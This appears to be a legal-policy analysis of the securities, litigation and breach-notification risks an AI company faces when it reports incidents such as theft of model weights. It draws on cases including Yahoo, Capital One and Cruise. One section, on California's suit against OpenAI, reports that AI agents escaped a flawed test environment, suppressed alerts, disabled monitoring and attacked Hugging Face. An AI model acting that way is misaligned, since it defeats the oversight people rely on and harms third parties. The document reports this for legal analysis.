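Suppose that in March a company tells the FBI that an intruder has copied its weights, and in June it assures investors that the weights have never left its control. If the investors later obtain the FBI report, they can use it to show that the company knew of the theft by March and that its June statement contradicted its own account to government. The report may also show who knew. A security team can discover a theft without the executives grasping its importance, but a senior lawyer or executive will normally approve a report to government, so it is hard for the company to argue that the people who spoke to investors did not know about the theft.

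Such a document is especially valuable to investors early in a lawsuit, because the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires them to set out specific facts that strongly suggest scienter, usually before the court lets them demand any of the company's documents. Many suits fail at this stage. A report that stays confidential doesn't help investors get past it, but one that leaks, or that an agency cites when it takes action against the company, may give them the fact they lack.

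*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a self-driving car case that shows how courts can use regulatory records. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Federal and state rules required it to tell regulators what had happened, but the public got the full account only after California suspended the company's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Michigan allowed key claims to proceed. The court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found the gaps large enough to support allegations of both falsity and scienter.

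Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, expect the new state AI laws to produce many more records of this kind. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports and confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, with the summaries due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and it prohibits material falsehoods in them. A developer whose report differs from its investor presentation could face a claim under the AI law if the report is wrong and a securities claim if the presentation is wrong. Connecticut requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous warnings about catastrophic risk. These summaries could later show what the leadership knew.

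A company's choice of terms also affects its legal risk. The court in the Cruise case accepted that investors would take "fully driverless" to mean that no safety driver was in the car, but it let claims over "Level 4" autonomy proceed because an industry standard defines that term. State AI laws create a similar problem with "critical safety incident", which they define in a way that doesn't cover the theft of model weights alone. A company whose weights have been stolen could therefore truthfully tell investors that it has had no critical safety incidents, and investors who don't know the definition would reasonably conclude that nothing serious had happened. Pao and colleagues recommend plain language in public statements, which avoids the problem with technical terms, but if the same company claimed "no serious security problems", that would be false in the ordinary sense of the words.

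They also recommend that one review process cover everything the company tells regulators, investors and the public. This makes contradictions less likely, but securities lawyers may then want to read a report before it goes to the FBI, while the security team wants help within hours.

It is less clear how much a voluntary report adds to the danger. Cruise was legally required to report, and its trouble came from what it had told the public. A company that reports nothing still has emails, access logs, board minutes and invoices from forensic investigators, any of which can prove what it knew. Securities suits about AI are also still rare. Pao and colleagues cite the consultancy Cornerstone Research, which counted 16 class actions filed in 2025, including every kind of claim about AI. A report therefore does the most harm to a company that plans to tell investors something different, or that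 hasn't yet decided what to tell them.

### What Yahoo's silence cost

Yahoo hid a breach until it was in the middle of a sale, which made the financial cost of the breach measurable. In December 2014 its security team learned that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts. Yahoo consulted law enforcement about the part of the intrusion that targeted 26 users, and it notified them, but it said nothing publicly about the wider theft for nearly two years. In its filings during that time, it warned only that breaches might occur. In July 2016 it agreed to sell its internet business to Verizon for $4.83 billion, and it stated in the agreement that it knew of no significant breaches.

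In September 2016 Yahoo disclosed that hackers had stolen data from at least 500 million accounts. In December it disclosed another theft, from 2013, which it said affected a billion accounts and later said affected all three billion. In February 2017 Verizon, which was buying Yahoo's internet business, cut its price by $350 million, or about 7 per cent. Yahoo also agreed to pay half of certain legal costs arising from the breaches and all the costs of shareholder lawsuits and the SEC's investigation. In 2018 the remaining company, renamed Altaba, paid the SEC $35 million for misleading investors, the first such penalty for failing to disclose a breach. It also paid shareholders $80 million to settle a class action.

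The payments for misleading investors came to $115 million, about a third of what the breaches took off the sale price. Nobody knows how much of that cut Yahoo would have avoided by disclosing in 2014, since Verizon was also worried about losing users and about future lawsuits. Yahoo was lucky that Verizon still wanted the business and that the breaches came out before the deal closed, when the two sides could settle the matter by changing the price. If Verizon had found out afterwards, it would have had a signed statement to sue on.

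Yahoo's limited report to law enforcement doesn't seem to have worsened its legal position. In its 2018 order, the SEC relied on what Yahoo's security team had told senior executives and lawyers in 2014. The report didn't help Yahoo with investors either, because telling the authorities in confidence doesn't correct a misleading filing.

### The sums at stake for AI companies

The same percentages come to very large sums at the leading AI companies. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion when it filed a draft prospectus in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion the same month. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November (AP, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in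 the biggest IPO*).

| Company and date | Valuation | Loss at 3.56%, the average fall after a hidden attack was discovered | Loss at 7.25%, Verizon's price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | $852 billion | $30 billion | $62 billion |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | $965 billion | $34 billion | $70 billion |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $1,500 billion | $53 billion | $109 billion |

These figures are probably too high for most breaches, because they apply percentages from much smaller businesses, and a single breach tends to affect a larger company's share price less. Even so, a tenth of the smallest loss in the table is about 3,000 times California's maximum fine for failing to report an incident.

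AI companies also raise money so often that they rarely have a good time to disclose a breach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, but had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. A company whose commitments so far exceed its cash is nearly always preparing to sell shares or borrow money.

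### What changes when a company lists

OpenAI still appears to be privately held. It confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026 and said it had not decided when to list, partly because it wanted to do some things that are "likely easier as a private company". Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), published its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Any serious breach that Anthropic discovered during those five and a half months might have had to go into the next version of the prospectus.

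A prospectus brings stricter liability than a private sale. It is part of the registration statement that a company files with the SEC, on Form S-1 in Anthropic's case. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that it needed to include. They don't have to prove scienter (intent to deceive or recklessness), and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can use that defense, which gives them a strong reason to ask about breaches. In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court contrasted section 11 with Rule 10b-5 because section 11 covers some pure omissions. But the form doesn't require a list of past breaches, so investors would probably base a claim on the section about risks.

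Anthropic's risk section is exceptionally long, at about 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It avoids the half-truth that cost Unisys money in one sentence, which says that the company's safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (quoted in ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*). This admission makes it harder for investors to complain that Anthropic presented the danger as hypothetical. But the sentence is about people getting round a model's safeguards, so it would not by itself tell investors about a theft of weights.

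Anthropic's models write much of its code, and the prospectus warns that their misbehaviour could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The prospectus also warns that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. ABC News quotes a passage on catastrophic risks that lists AI systems being "misused, replicated, weaponized", which could describe what happens after a theft. General warnings like these offer little protection to a company that already knows of a particular theft and doesn't mention it.

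A hidden breach doesn't automatically give buyers a large claim under section 11, because they can recover damages only if the shares' value falls below the offer price. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion. The shares were trading at about $95 by mid-afternoon on the first day, so they would have had to fall by more than 12 per cent before buyers had any damages to claim. At a value 5 per cent below the offer price, the possible claims would total about $4 billion, less any part of the fall that the company could attribute to other causes.

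Investors who bought on the open market may also struggle to sue under section 11, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that they must trace their shares to the registration statement. If employees' existing, unregistered shares enter the market on the first day, a later buyer may be unable to show that the shares they bought were registered.

### The four-day clock and the way to stop it

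Once a company has listed, it has four business days to disclose a material cyber incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. The four days run from when the company decides that the incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident, but it must decide without unreasonable delay. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but can leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

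It would be hard to judge whether a theft of weights is material. When it adopted the rule, the SEC stressed that harm to a company's reputation or competitive position can count even if the immediate financial loss is small. A rival obtaining a copy of the company's best model seems to be that kind of harm. But a company worth $1.5 trillion might argue that it will replace the model within months, or that the thief lacks the computing power to sell it widely.

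A listed company can delay the filing only by going to the government. The US attorney general has to determine that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notify the SEC in writing. The delay lasts up to 30 days, and the attorney general can extend it by another 30 and then, in extraordinary national-security cases, by 60 more. Companies send their requests through the FBI, which will process a request only if it arrives as soon as the company has decided that the incident is material. A request doesn't pause the filing deadline, so a company that wants a delay should talk to the FBI before it decides whether the incident is material.

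AT&T obtained such a delay in 2024, after hackers took records of calls and texts from nearly all its mobile customers. It learned of the theft in April, the Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and the company told the public in July. Reporting to the government allowed AT&T to postpone disclosure, the opposite of what executives usually fear. Theft of a frontier model by a foreign intelligence service might also qualify, but the company would have to show that disclosing the theft would be dangerous, not just that the theft was. SEC staff have also said that consulting the Justice Department does not in itself make an incident material, which removes one reason not to consult it.

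Item 1.05 still appears to be in force in late 2026, though its future is uncertain. In May 2025, five banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal it, arguing that early public disclosure interferes with confidential reporting to government and gives extortionists leverage over their victims. The SEC adopted the rule by three votes to two in 2023, and both commissioners who voted against it were in the majority by 2025. Repeal would require a formal proposal, public comment and another vote.

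### What the end of the SolarWinds case implies

The SEC has become less aggressive about breaches. In 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a software company with thousands of government and business customers. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in 2023. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about how SolarWinds had first announced the attack, and warned against judging such statements with hindsight. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, but said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

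Companies probably have less reason than in 2023 to fear that the SEC will punish an honest but incomplete early announcement. Misleading investors about security is still legally risky. Before the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds, the judge had allowed it to pursue a fraud claim over a page on the company's website that described strong password and access controls. The page was written for customers, but investors could read it too. AI companies publish similar descriptions, some of them in the safety frameworks that California requires. The SEC's withdrawal also doesn't stop private investors from suing. SolarWinds had already paid its shareholders $26 million to settle their suit.

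### When hiding a breach costs more than the breach

In a private funding round, an honest answer can cost a company far less than a false one. For the $100 billion company in the previous section, which was raising $10 billion, disclosing the breach would cost an extra 0.3 per cent of its shares, worth about $320 million. If it denied the breach and the investors found out, they could in some cases return their shares and recover the whole $10 billion under California's securities law. That is about 30 times the cost of disclosure, though the company would get the shares back. A company that had already spent the money on computing power might struggle to repay it.

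This comparison assumes that the investors still want to buy. If disclosure would end the round, a desperate company may prefer to risk staying silent. It would have to keep the breach secret for years, because investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 for up to five years after the violation, provided they do so within two years of discovering the facts. Its employees may also have a financial reason to report the concealment, because the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The programme covers private companies too.

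## Lawsuits: how a report can become evidence

After a breach, investors, users whose data leaked, business customers and state attorneys general may all sue, and all of them can demand the company's internal documents. Lawyers therefore worry that whatever a company writes for the government will later help somebody sue it.

Lawsuits can follow disclosure within days. In November 2025 hackers broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, and took the names, email addresses and other details of some OpenAI users. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025), a Californian filed a class action against both companies on 1 December. OpenAI had announced the breach less than a week earlier.

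### What a plaintiff can demand

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. In federal court, a party can get anything relevant, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. Someone suing an AI company for allegedly neglecting security could ask for access logs, emails, board papers and any letter the company sent to the FBI. The FBI may keep its copy secret, but the plaintiff can ask the company for its own copy. A judge can limit who sees such documents, so discovery doesn't always make them public.

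Two legal protections let a company refuse to hand over certain documents and communications in a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It can also cover communications with consultants, such as cybersecurity investigators, whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a company, its lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A court can override work-product protection if the other side has a substantial need for a document and no other way to get the equivalent. Courts rarely do this after a breach, because plaintiffs can usually obtain the logs and hire their own expert to read them.

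Neither protection covers facts. If an intruder got in through an unpatched server on 3 March, the company has to say so when asked under oath, even if it learned this from a privileged memo. The memo itself stays secret, along with the lawyer's opinion on whether leaving the server unpatched was negligent.

### How plaintiffs obtain forensic reports

After a serious breach, outside investigators often write a forensic report explaining how the intruder got in, which defences failed and what the company should fix. The report is very strong evidence for a plaintiff because it comes from the company's own expert. The company will claim that the report is privileged or work product, and the court will ask why the investigators wrote it. If the company would have needed the report to repair its systems even without a lawsuit, the claim usually fails.

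Capital One, an American bank, lost this argument in 2020. A hacker had stolen data on about 100 million of its customers in 2019. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they engaged the security firm Mandiant to investigate "as directed by counsel". But Capital One had retained Mandiant since 2015, and a contract from January 2019 already covered the same work. The bank first paid from a retainer that it had recorded as a "business critical" expense, then from its cybersecurity budget, and only later relabelled those payments as legal costs. About fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm received Mandiant's report, according to the law firm Willkie (2020).

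Capital One's customers sued over the breach and asked for Mandiant's report. The court considered whether a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant began work, which nobody disputed, and whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report without one. The main change after the breach was that lawyers now gave Mandiant its instructions, and a magistrate judge found that Capital One had not shown the report would have been different without a lawsuit. In *In re Capital One*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld that finding and ordered the bank to hand over the report under a protective order.

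The next important case involved Clark Hill, a law firm that had gone to the FBI. The firm was helping the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui apply for asylum when a hacker stole his confidential information and put it online. Guo sued the firm. Both sides believed that the hacker was linked to the Chinese government, according to Hunton's *D.C. Court Rejects Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Protections*. Judge Boasberg (2021) begins his opinion, *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al*, by remarking that cyber-attacks and the lawsuits that follow them have become routine.

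Clark Hill said it had run two investigations, one by the security company eSentire for business purposes and another by the consultancy Duff & Phelps for Clark Hill's lawyers. But Business Law Today's *Wengui v. Clark Hill* notes that the firm also said its understanding of the cause of the breach came solely from Duff & Phelps. The documents Clark Hill produced contained no eSentire findings on the cause. The court concluded that Clark Hill would have needed the Duff & Phelps report for business reasons anyway, partly because it had shared the report with its leadership, its IT staff and the FBI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Another Federal Court Decision Underscores the Importance of Preserving Privilege*.

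Later in 2021, a court also ordered Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, to produce a forensic report. The company's contract with the investigators said they would find out whether a breach had happened. The court reasoned that Rutter's could hardly have been preparing for a lawsuit over a breach when it didn't yet know whether there had been one. The investigators had also worked alongside Rutter's IT staff and sent their findings straight to the company.

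Two companies sued over earlier breaches had kept some documents from plaintiffs. After hackers stole card details from Target in 2013, the card companies required an investigation, and Target accepted that plaintiffs could see that work. A separate team worked only for Target's lawyers, and in 2015 a court let Target withhold that team's findings. Experian, a credit-reporting company, had used the security firm Mandiant before its 2015 breach, as Capital One later did before its own, but a court found that Mandiant's earlier work for Experian was separate from its breach investigation. Mandiant sent its findings on the breach to Experian's outside lawyers, and Experian's own response team saw only a redacted version.

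Sharing their reports with government counted against Capital One and Clark Hill, but it probably didn't decide either case. The magistrate judge in *Capital One* said that giving the report to regulators did not necessarily waive its protection, according to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel*. He treated the report's wide circulation as a sign that the bank had wanted it for business and regulatory reasons. Even if neither had shared its report with government, Capital One would still have had two nearly identical contracts, and Clark Hill would have had no other account of what had gone wrong.

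Courts in different regions also apply different tests. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, protects a document as work product even if litigation was a secondary reason for writing it, as long as the company would not have produced much the same document anyway. The court in Experian's case applied that rule. AI companies in San Francisco therefore have a somewhat better chance of keeping a report private than Capital One did in Virginia, but they can still lose. In 2023 a federal court in Seattle, also in the Ninth Circuit, made the hotel and pub company McMenamins hand over a forensic report on a ransomware attack.

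A more recent ruling favours companies. In October 2025 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, considered a dispute over internal investigations at FirstEnergy, an electricity company involved in a bribery scandal. A lower court had ordered FirstEnergy to give shareholders the lawyers' files because the company had used the results for business decisions. The appeals court blocked the order. It held that privilege depends on whether the company wanted legal advice, whatever it did with the advice afterwards. If other courts apply this reasoning to breaches, showing a document to the FBI will be weaker evidence of why the company commissioned it.

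### Why showing a document to one agency can expose it to everyone

A company can still lose the privilege that keeps a document secret in court, usually by showing the document to an outsider. Lawyers call this waiver. Companies have often argued for an exception called selective waiver, which would let them show privileged material to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. The Eighth Circuit accepted the idea in 1978, but nearly every other federal appeals court to consider it has rejected it.

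The Ninth Circuit rejected selective waiver in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012). Marc Toberoff, a Hollywood lawyer, represented the heirs of Superman's creators in a dispute with DC Comics. Someone took confidential files from his office and sent them to DC. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate, and they subpoenaed the files, promising not to share them outside the government unless the law required it. After he handed them over, DC argued that he had waived the privilege, and the court agreed. It held that the subpoena didn't make the handover involuntary, because Toberoff had asked for the investigation, and that the prosecutors' promise didn't preserve the privilege.

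An AI company in San Francisco that gives the FBI a privileged account of how someone stole its model would be in much the same position as Toberoff. State law governs attorney-client privilege in most class actions over data breaches, but it might not exempt the company from the rule. In 2004 a California appeals court held that the drug distributor McKesson could not withhold an internal investigation from plaintiffs after sharing it with federal authorities, even under confidentiality agreements.

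Work-product protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. A company usually waives it only by giving the document to an opponent, or by making it much easier for an opponent to obtain. The FBI is arguably on the company's side when it is looking for the thief, but a regulator that might fine the company is not. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) finds that courts disagree about whether sharing with law enforcement or regulators waives either protection in suits by private plaintiffs. Federal statutes preserve privilege for certain reports about cyber incidents.

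The legal risk depends largely on what the company discloses. If it tells the FBI only that on 3 March an intruder using certain internet addresses copied the weights of an unreleased model, it waives little, because those facts were never privileged. If it adds that its investigators blame management for postponing a security upgrade, it reveals an analysis that plaintiffs might otherwise never have seen. Under the federal rules, a deliberate disclosure to a federal agency can also expose other documents on the same subject, if fairness requires a court to consider them together with what was disclosed.

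Even a notice that states only the basic facts can hurt the company in court, because a company's own statements are generally admissible against it. As in investor suits, the notice could show when the company knew of the theft, though other records usually show that too. A forensic report is more dangerous because it may contain everything plaintiffs need to argue negligence.

Lawyers often try to avoid waiver by briefing officials orally, but this isn't entirely safe. In 2017 a magistrate judge in Miami ruled that a law firm had waived protection for its notes of witness interviews by describing them aloud to the SEC. The descriptions gave the agency much the same information as the notes would have.

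### What lawyers leave unwritten

Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with breaches to learn how worries about privilege change what happens after an attack. None of the 23 lawyers always asked investigators for a final written report, and about half routinely told them not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers wanted a formal report in less than 5 per cent of cases, because it "would have to document all the screw ups".

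Several lawyers said that *Capital One* had changed their advice. One used to get a written report in about three quarters of cases, but later did without one in more than three quarters. Another preferred to be able to tell plaintiffs that no written report existed.

When lawyers do allow a written report, they edit it closely. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days because they didn't want the document to call a server vulnerable. Lawyers especially dislike written recommendations. Suppose investigators recommend nine improvements and the company makes three. If an intruder later exploits a weakness that one of the other six would have fixed, the list becomes evidence that the company ignored its own experts.

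Lawyers also limit who can talk to whom. Many want to join any conversation about what went wrong, and they keep the main discussions to a small group of decision-makers. They sometimes ask the engineers who know the systems best to answer a question and then leave the call. Many lawyers also prefer to hire a security firm that has never worked for the client, because courts are more likely to accept that such a firm is there to help the lawyers. The new firm must then learn the network while the intruder may still be inside it. One investigator complained that evidence can disappear while everyone waits for the lawyers.

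The same caution affects what companies tell the government. Most of the lawyers were willing to brief law enforcement orally, and several said the FBI understood the problem and was content with oral briefings. They differed more over regulators. One always complied with the SEC, because his clients would have to deal with it again, while many thought it was not worth complying with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. One firm never gave any regulator a document. The lawyer who always complied with the SEC was more cautious with law enforcement, because agencies such as the FTC often ask for anything a company has given to another part of government.

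Worry about privilege therefore seems to affect how companies report to the FBI more than whether they report. A phone call may be enough to open an investigation, but it is a poor way to pass on technical detail. One investigator, talking about advice to clients, said nobody could read out 7,000 internet addresses for them to block. Such addresses are plain facts, so a company could put them in writing with little risk to privilege. Yet one lawyer said opposing lawyers had refused to share this kind of information with him, which he thought harmed everyone trying to defend a network.

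Schwarcz and colleagues think that lawyers worry too much about lawsuits. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and many of the suits that are filed end before discovery, often because the plaintiffs cannot show that the breach harmed them. The researchers suspect that the emphasis on privilege helps lawyers keep control of a profitable business. In place of privilege, they propose protecting work done in response to a breach whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to publish standard information about the attack. Companies could then investigate candidly, and plaintiffs and regulators would still learn what happened.

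They acknowledge that their interviews can't show how common each practice is. They found many of the lawyers through insurers' lists of approved firms and did not interview companies' general counsel. The strictest habits were most common at firms that handle many small cases for insurers. A leading AI company would more likely hire a large, expensive firm. Lawyers at such firms were more willing to commission a written report, for example when a regulator would want to see that the company had responded properly. But a large AI company is a more attractive target for a lawsuit than most of these lawyers' clients, so its lawyers may be just as careful.

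### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face that July. The case differs from an ordinary breach because OpenAI's own AI agents carried out the attack, but it shows how a state can use a company's account of a security failure.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in an environment it knew was flawed, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", a phrase Huo (2026) also highlights in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The state is suing under public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It wants a court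 to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The state is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Eighty violations by each defendant would total only $400,000, but courts can count each misleading message to the public as a separate violation. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 a violation, over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

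Bonta draws partly on OpenAI's own publications. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October announcement that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. In the complaint, he uses as evidence of poor monitoring OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

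The most damaging number came from OpenAI itself, which told the state attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents during testing more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The state served a subpoena on 30 September, and the larger number appeared in a public court filing less than seven weeks later. A company considering a confidential report would notice how quickly that number became public. It might also notice that the gap between the two figures helps a state that accuses the company of misleading the public.

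A company may have good legal reasons to withhold documents, but an attorney general can present the refusal as part of the wrongdoing. Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and had worked constructively with Bonta's office.

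The state inquiries into OpenAI don't appear to have started with a voluntary, confidential report. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. By early August, fifteen state attorneys general had told it to keep all material about the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Destroying relevant documents after that could bring separate penalties. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and California announced its investigation in September. Hugging Face had discovered the attack itself, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret by saying nothing.

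A company whose weights had been stolen could present itself as the victim, which OpenAI could not easily do, but victims may get less sympathy than they once did. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) argue that the SEC departed sharply from the government's usual treatment of victims when it pursued the law firm Covington & Burling after hackers broke into the firm's systems. The SEC wanted the names of clients whose files the hackers might have seen, and in 2023 a judge ordered the firm to hand over seven names.

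### Whether silence avoids the lawsuit

Staying silent about a breach prevents a lawsuit only if nobody else discovers it. If someone does, plaintiffs can sue, ask for the company's internal documents, and argue that it hid the breach from them.

Suppose a breach has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public if the company says nothing and a 15 per cent chance if it reports to the FBI, and that publicity always leads to a lawsuit. If the suit would cost $100 million after a report, reporting has an expected cost of $15 million. Silence is cheaper unless concealment would raise the cost of the suit above $150 million. If the breach already had a 50 per cent chance of becoming public, and reporting raised that to 55 per cent, reporting would be cheaper as long as concealment raised the cost above $110 million. The fear of lawsuits is therefore a stronger reason to stay silent about a breach that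 nobody else is likely to notice, as is often the case with a quiet theft of model weights.

But such a theft leaves few people able to sue, at least at first. Federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, and users whose data the intruder never touched would struggle to show one. Schwarcz and colleagues note that the chance of a lawsuit depends partly on how many records the breach affected and whether it exposed financial information. Apart from investors, the most likely plaintiffs are people later harmed by someone using the stolen model. They might argue that the company should have secured the weights better, or that an early warning could have prevented the harm. A prompt report to the FBI would prove when the company knew, but it would also be the company's best evidence that it had tried to stop the thief.

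Failing to report a breach is most dangerous for a company that the government is already investigating. The FTC was examining Uber's security when hackers stole its data in 2016, and Joseph Sullivan, the company's security chief, concealed the theft from the agency. A jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and hiding a felony, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in March 2025.

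## Breach-notification laws and regulators

Uber broke the law by keeping its 2016 breach secret, because the hackers had taken drivers' licence numbers and every American state requires companies to tell people when they lose such data. If the hackers had taken only Uber's source code, no breach-notification law would have applied. Similarly, these laws don't require an AI company to disclose the theft of its model weights unless the intruder also took personal data. One reason a company might not report the theft to government is the worry that somebody will then check whether personal data was taken too.

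### Which data the laws cover

State breach-notification laws list the kinds of data they cover. California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), applies when an unauthorised person acquires unencrypted personal information, or when the company reasonably believes this has happened. Encrypted data counts only if the intruder also got the key. Personal information means a person's name together with an item such as a social security, passport or driving licence number, bank details with an access code, medical or health-insurance information, a fingerprint or genetic data. A username or email address together with its password also counts.

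The law's list leaves out much that users would consider private, such as a name with a phone number. A chatbot conversation isn't covered in itself, but one in which a named user describes an illness might be, because the law defines medical information to include a person's mental or physical condition. After a theft of chat records, a company might have to search millions of conversations to find out how many people it must notify.

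Uber's breach shows how much the list leaves out. It affected 57 million people, but only about 600,000 of them, roughly 1 per cent, had their driver's licence numbers stolen.

### California's deadlines

Since January 2026, companies have had 30 calendar days from discovering a breach to notify affected Californians. A company that notifies more than 500 Californians must also send the state attorney general a copy of the notice within 15 days of notifying them. Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements* notes that companies have had to send this copy since 2012, but previously had no deadline. Several other states, including New York and Florida, also give companies 30 days to notify residents.

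These notices are public disclosures. The attorney general receives a copy and publishes it in an online database, and the statute says the notices do not count as confidential investigation files. By contrast, the incident reports that California's AI law requires are exempt from public-records requests.

California used to require notice of a breach "without unreasonable delay". *SB 446* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says this was too vague. By June 2025 the attorney general had received more than 240 notices that year, many of them over a year after the intruder first got in. Some of that time probably passed before the companies noticed anything, and the new law's deadline can't shorten that part because it runs from discovery. The law also allows companies extra time to work out the scope of a breach and restore their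 systems, so a slow investigation can still postpone the notice. The committee had no opposition to the bill on file, and no legislator voted against it on the floor of either house, so businesses may not have expected the deadline to cost them much.

### What a million users could cost

The larger sums come from California's privacy act, which lets people sue after a breach without proving how much money they lost. The text on FindLaw sets damages at $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, or the actual loss if greater. *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* (Cole and Ocampo, 2025) gives the inflation-adjusted range as $107 to $799. The next adjustment is due on 1 January 2027, according to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack.

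For one million affected users, the minimum is $107 million and the maximum is $799 million. "Consumer" here means a resident of California. Californians are about 12 per cent of Americans, so a breach affecting one million of them would typically affect around eight million users across the country.

Plaintiffs still have to show that the intruder took unencrypted data of a listed kind because the company had failed to maintain reasonable security. They must also give the company 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the violation, although improving security after the breach doesn't count as a fix. A court choosing a figure within the range can consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was and how much the company is worth. A rich AI company that had hidden a breach would have reason to fear the top of the range. If prompt notice led to the minimum and concealment to the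 maximum, hiding the breach would save money only if the chance of discovery was below about 13 per cent.

Actual settlements are much smaller. An early case that cited the act ended with a fund of $400,000 for about 200,000 people, or $2 each, according to the National Law Review. More recently, California Pizza Kitchen faced five class actions after a ransomware attack exposed data on more than 100,000 current and former employees. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Data Breach Class Action Settlement Approval Affirmed by Ninth Circuit* (2025) reports that the settlement gave Californians $100 each in statutory damages. But the company had to pay only people who filed valid claims, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Shoots Down Fee Award in Data Breach Class Action* (2025). If 5 per cent of a million users claimed $100 each, a company would owe $5 million plus lawyers' fees.

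California's attorney general can also sue. Under the privacy act, the attorney general can seek up to $2,663 for each violation, or $7,988 if it was intentional or involved a child's data. The state's notification law sets no penalty, so the attorney general enforces it through the unfair-competition law. Recording Law's *California Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) gives the example of Blackbaud, a software company that paid California $6.75 million in 2024 over a breach affecting millions of people.

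### The 72-hour rule in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives companies much less time. They must report a breach of personal data to a national regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. Late reporting can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

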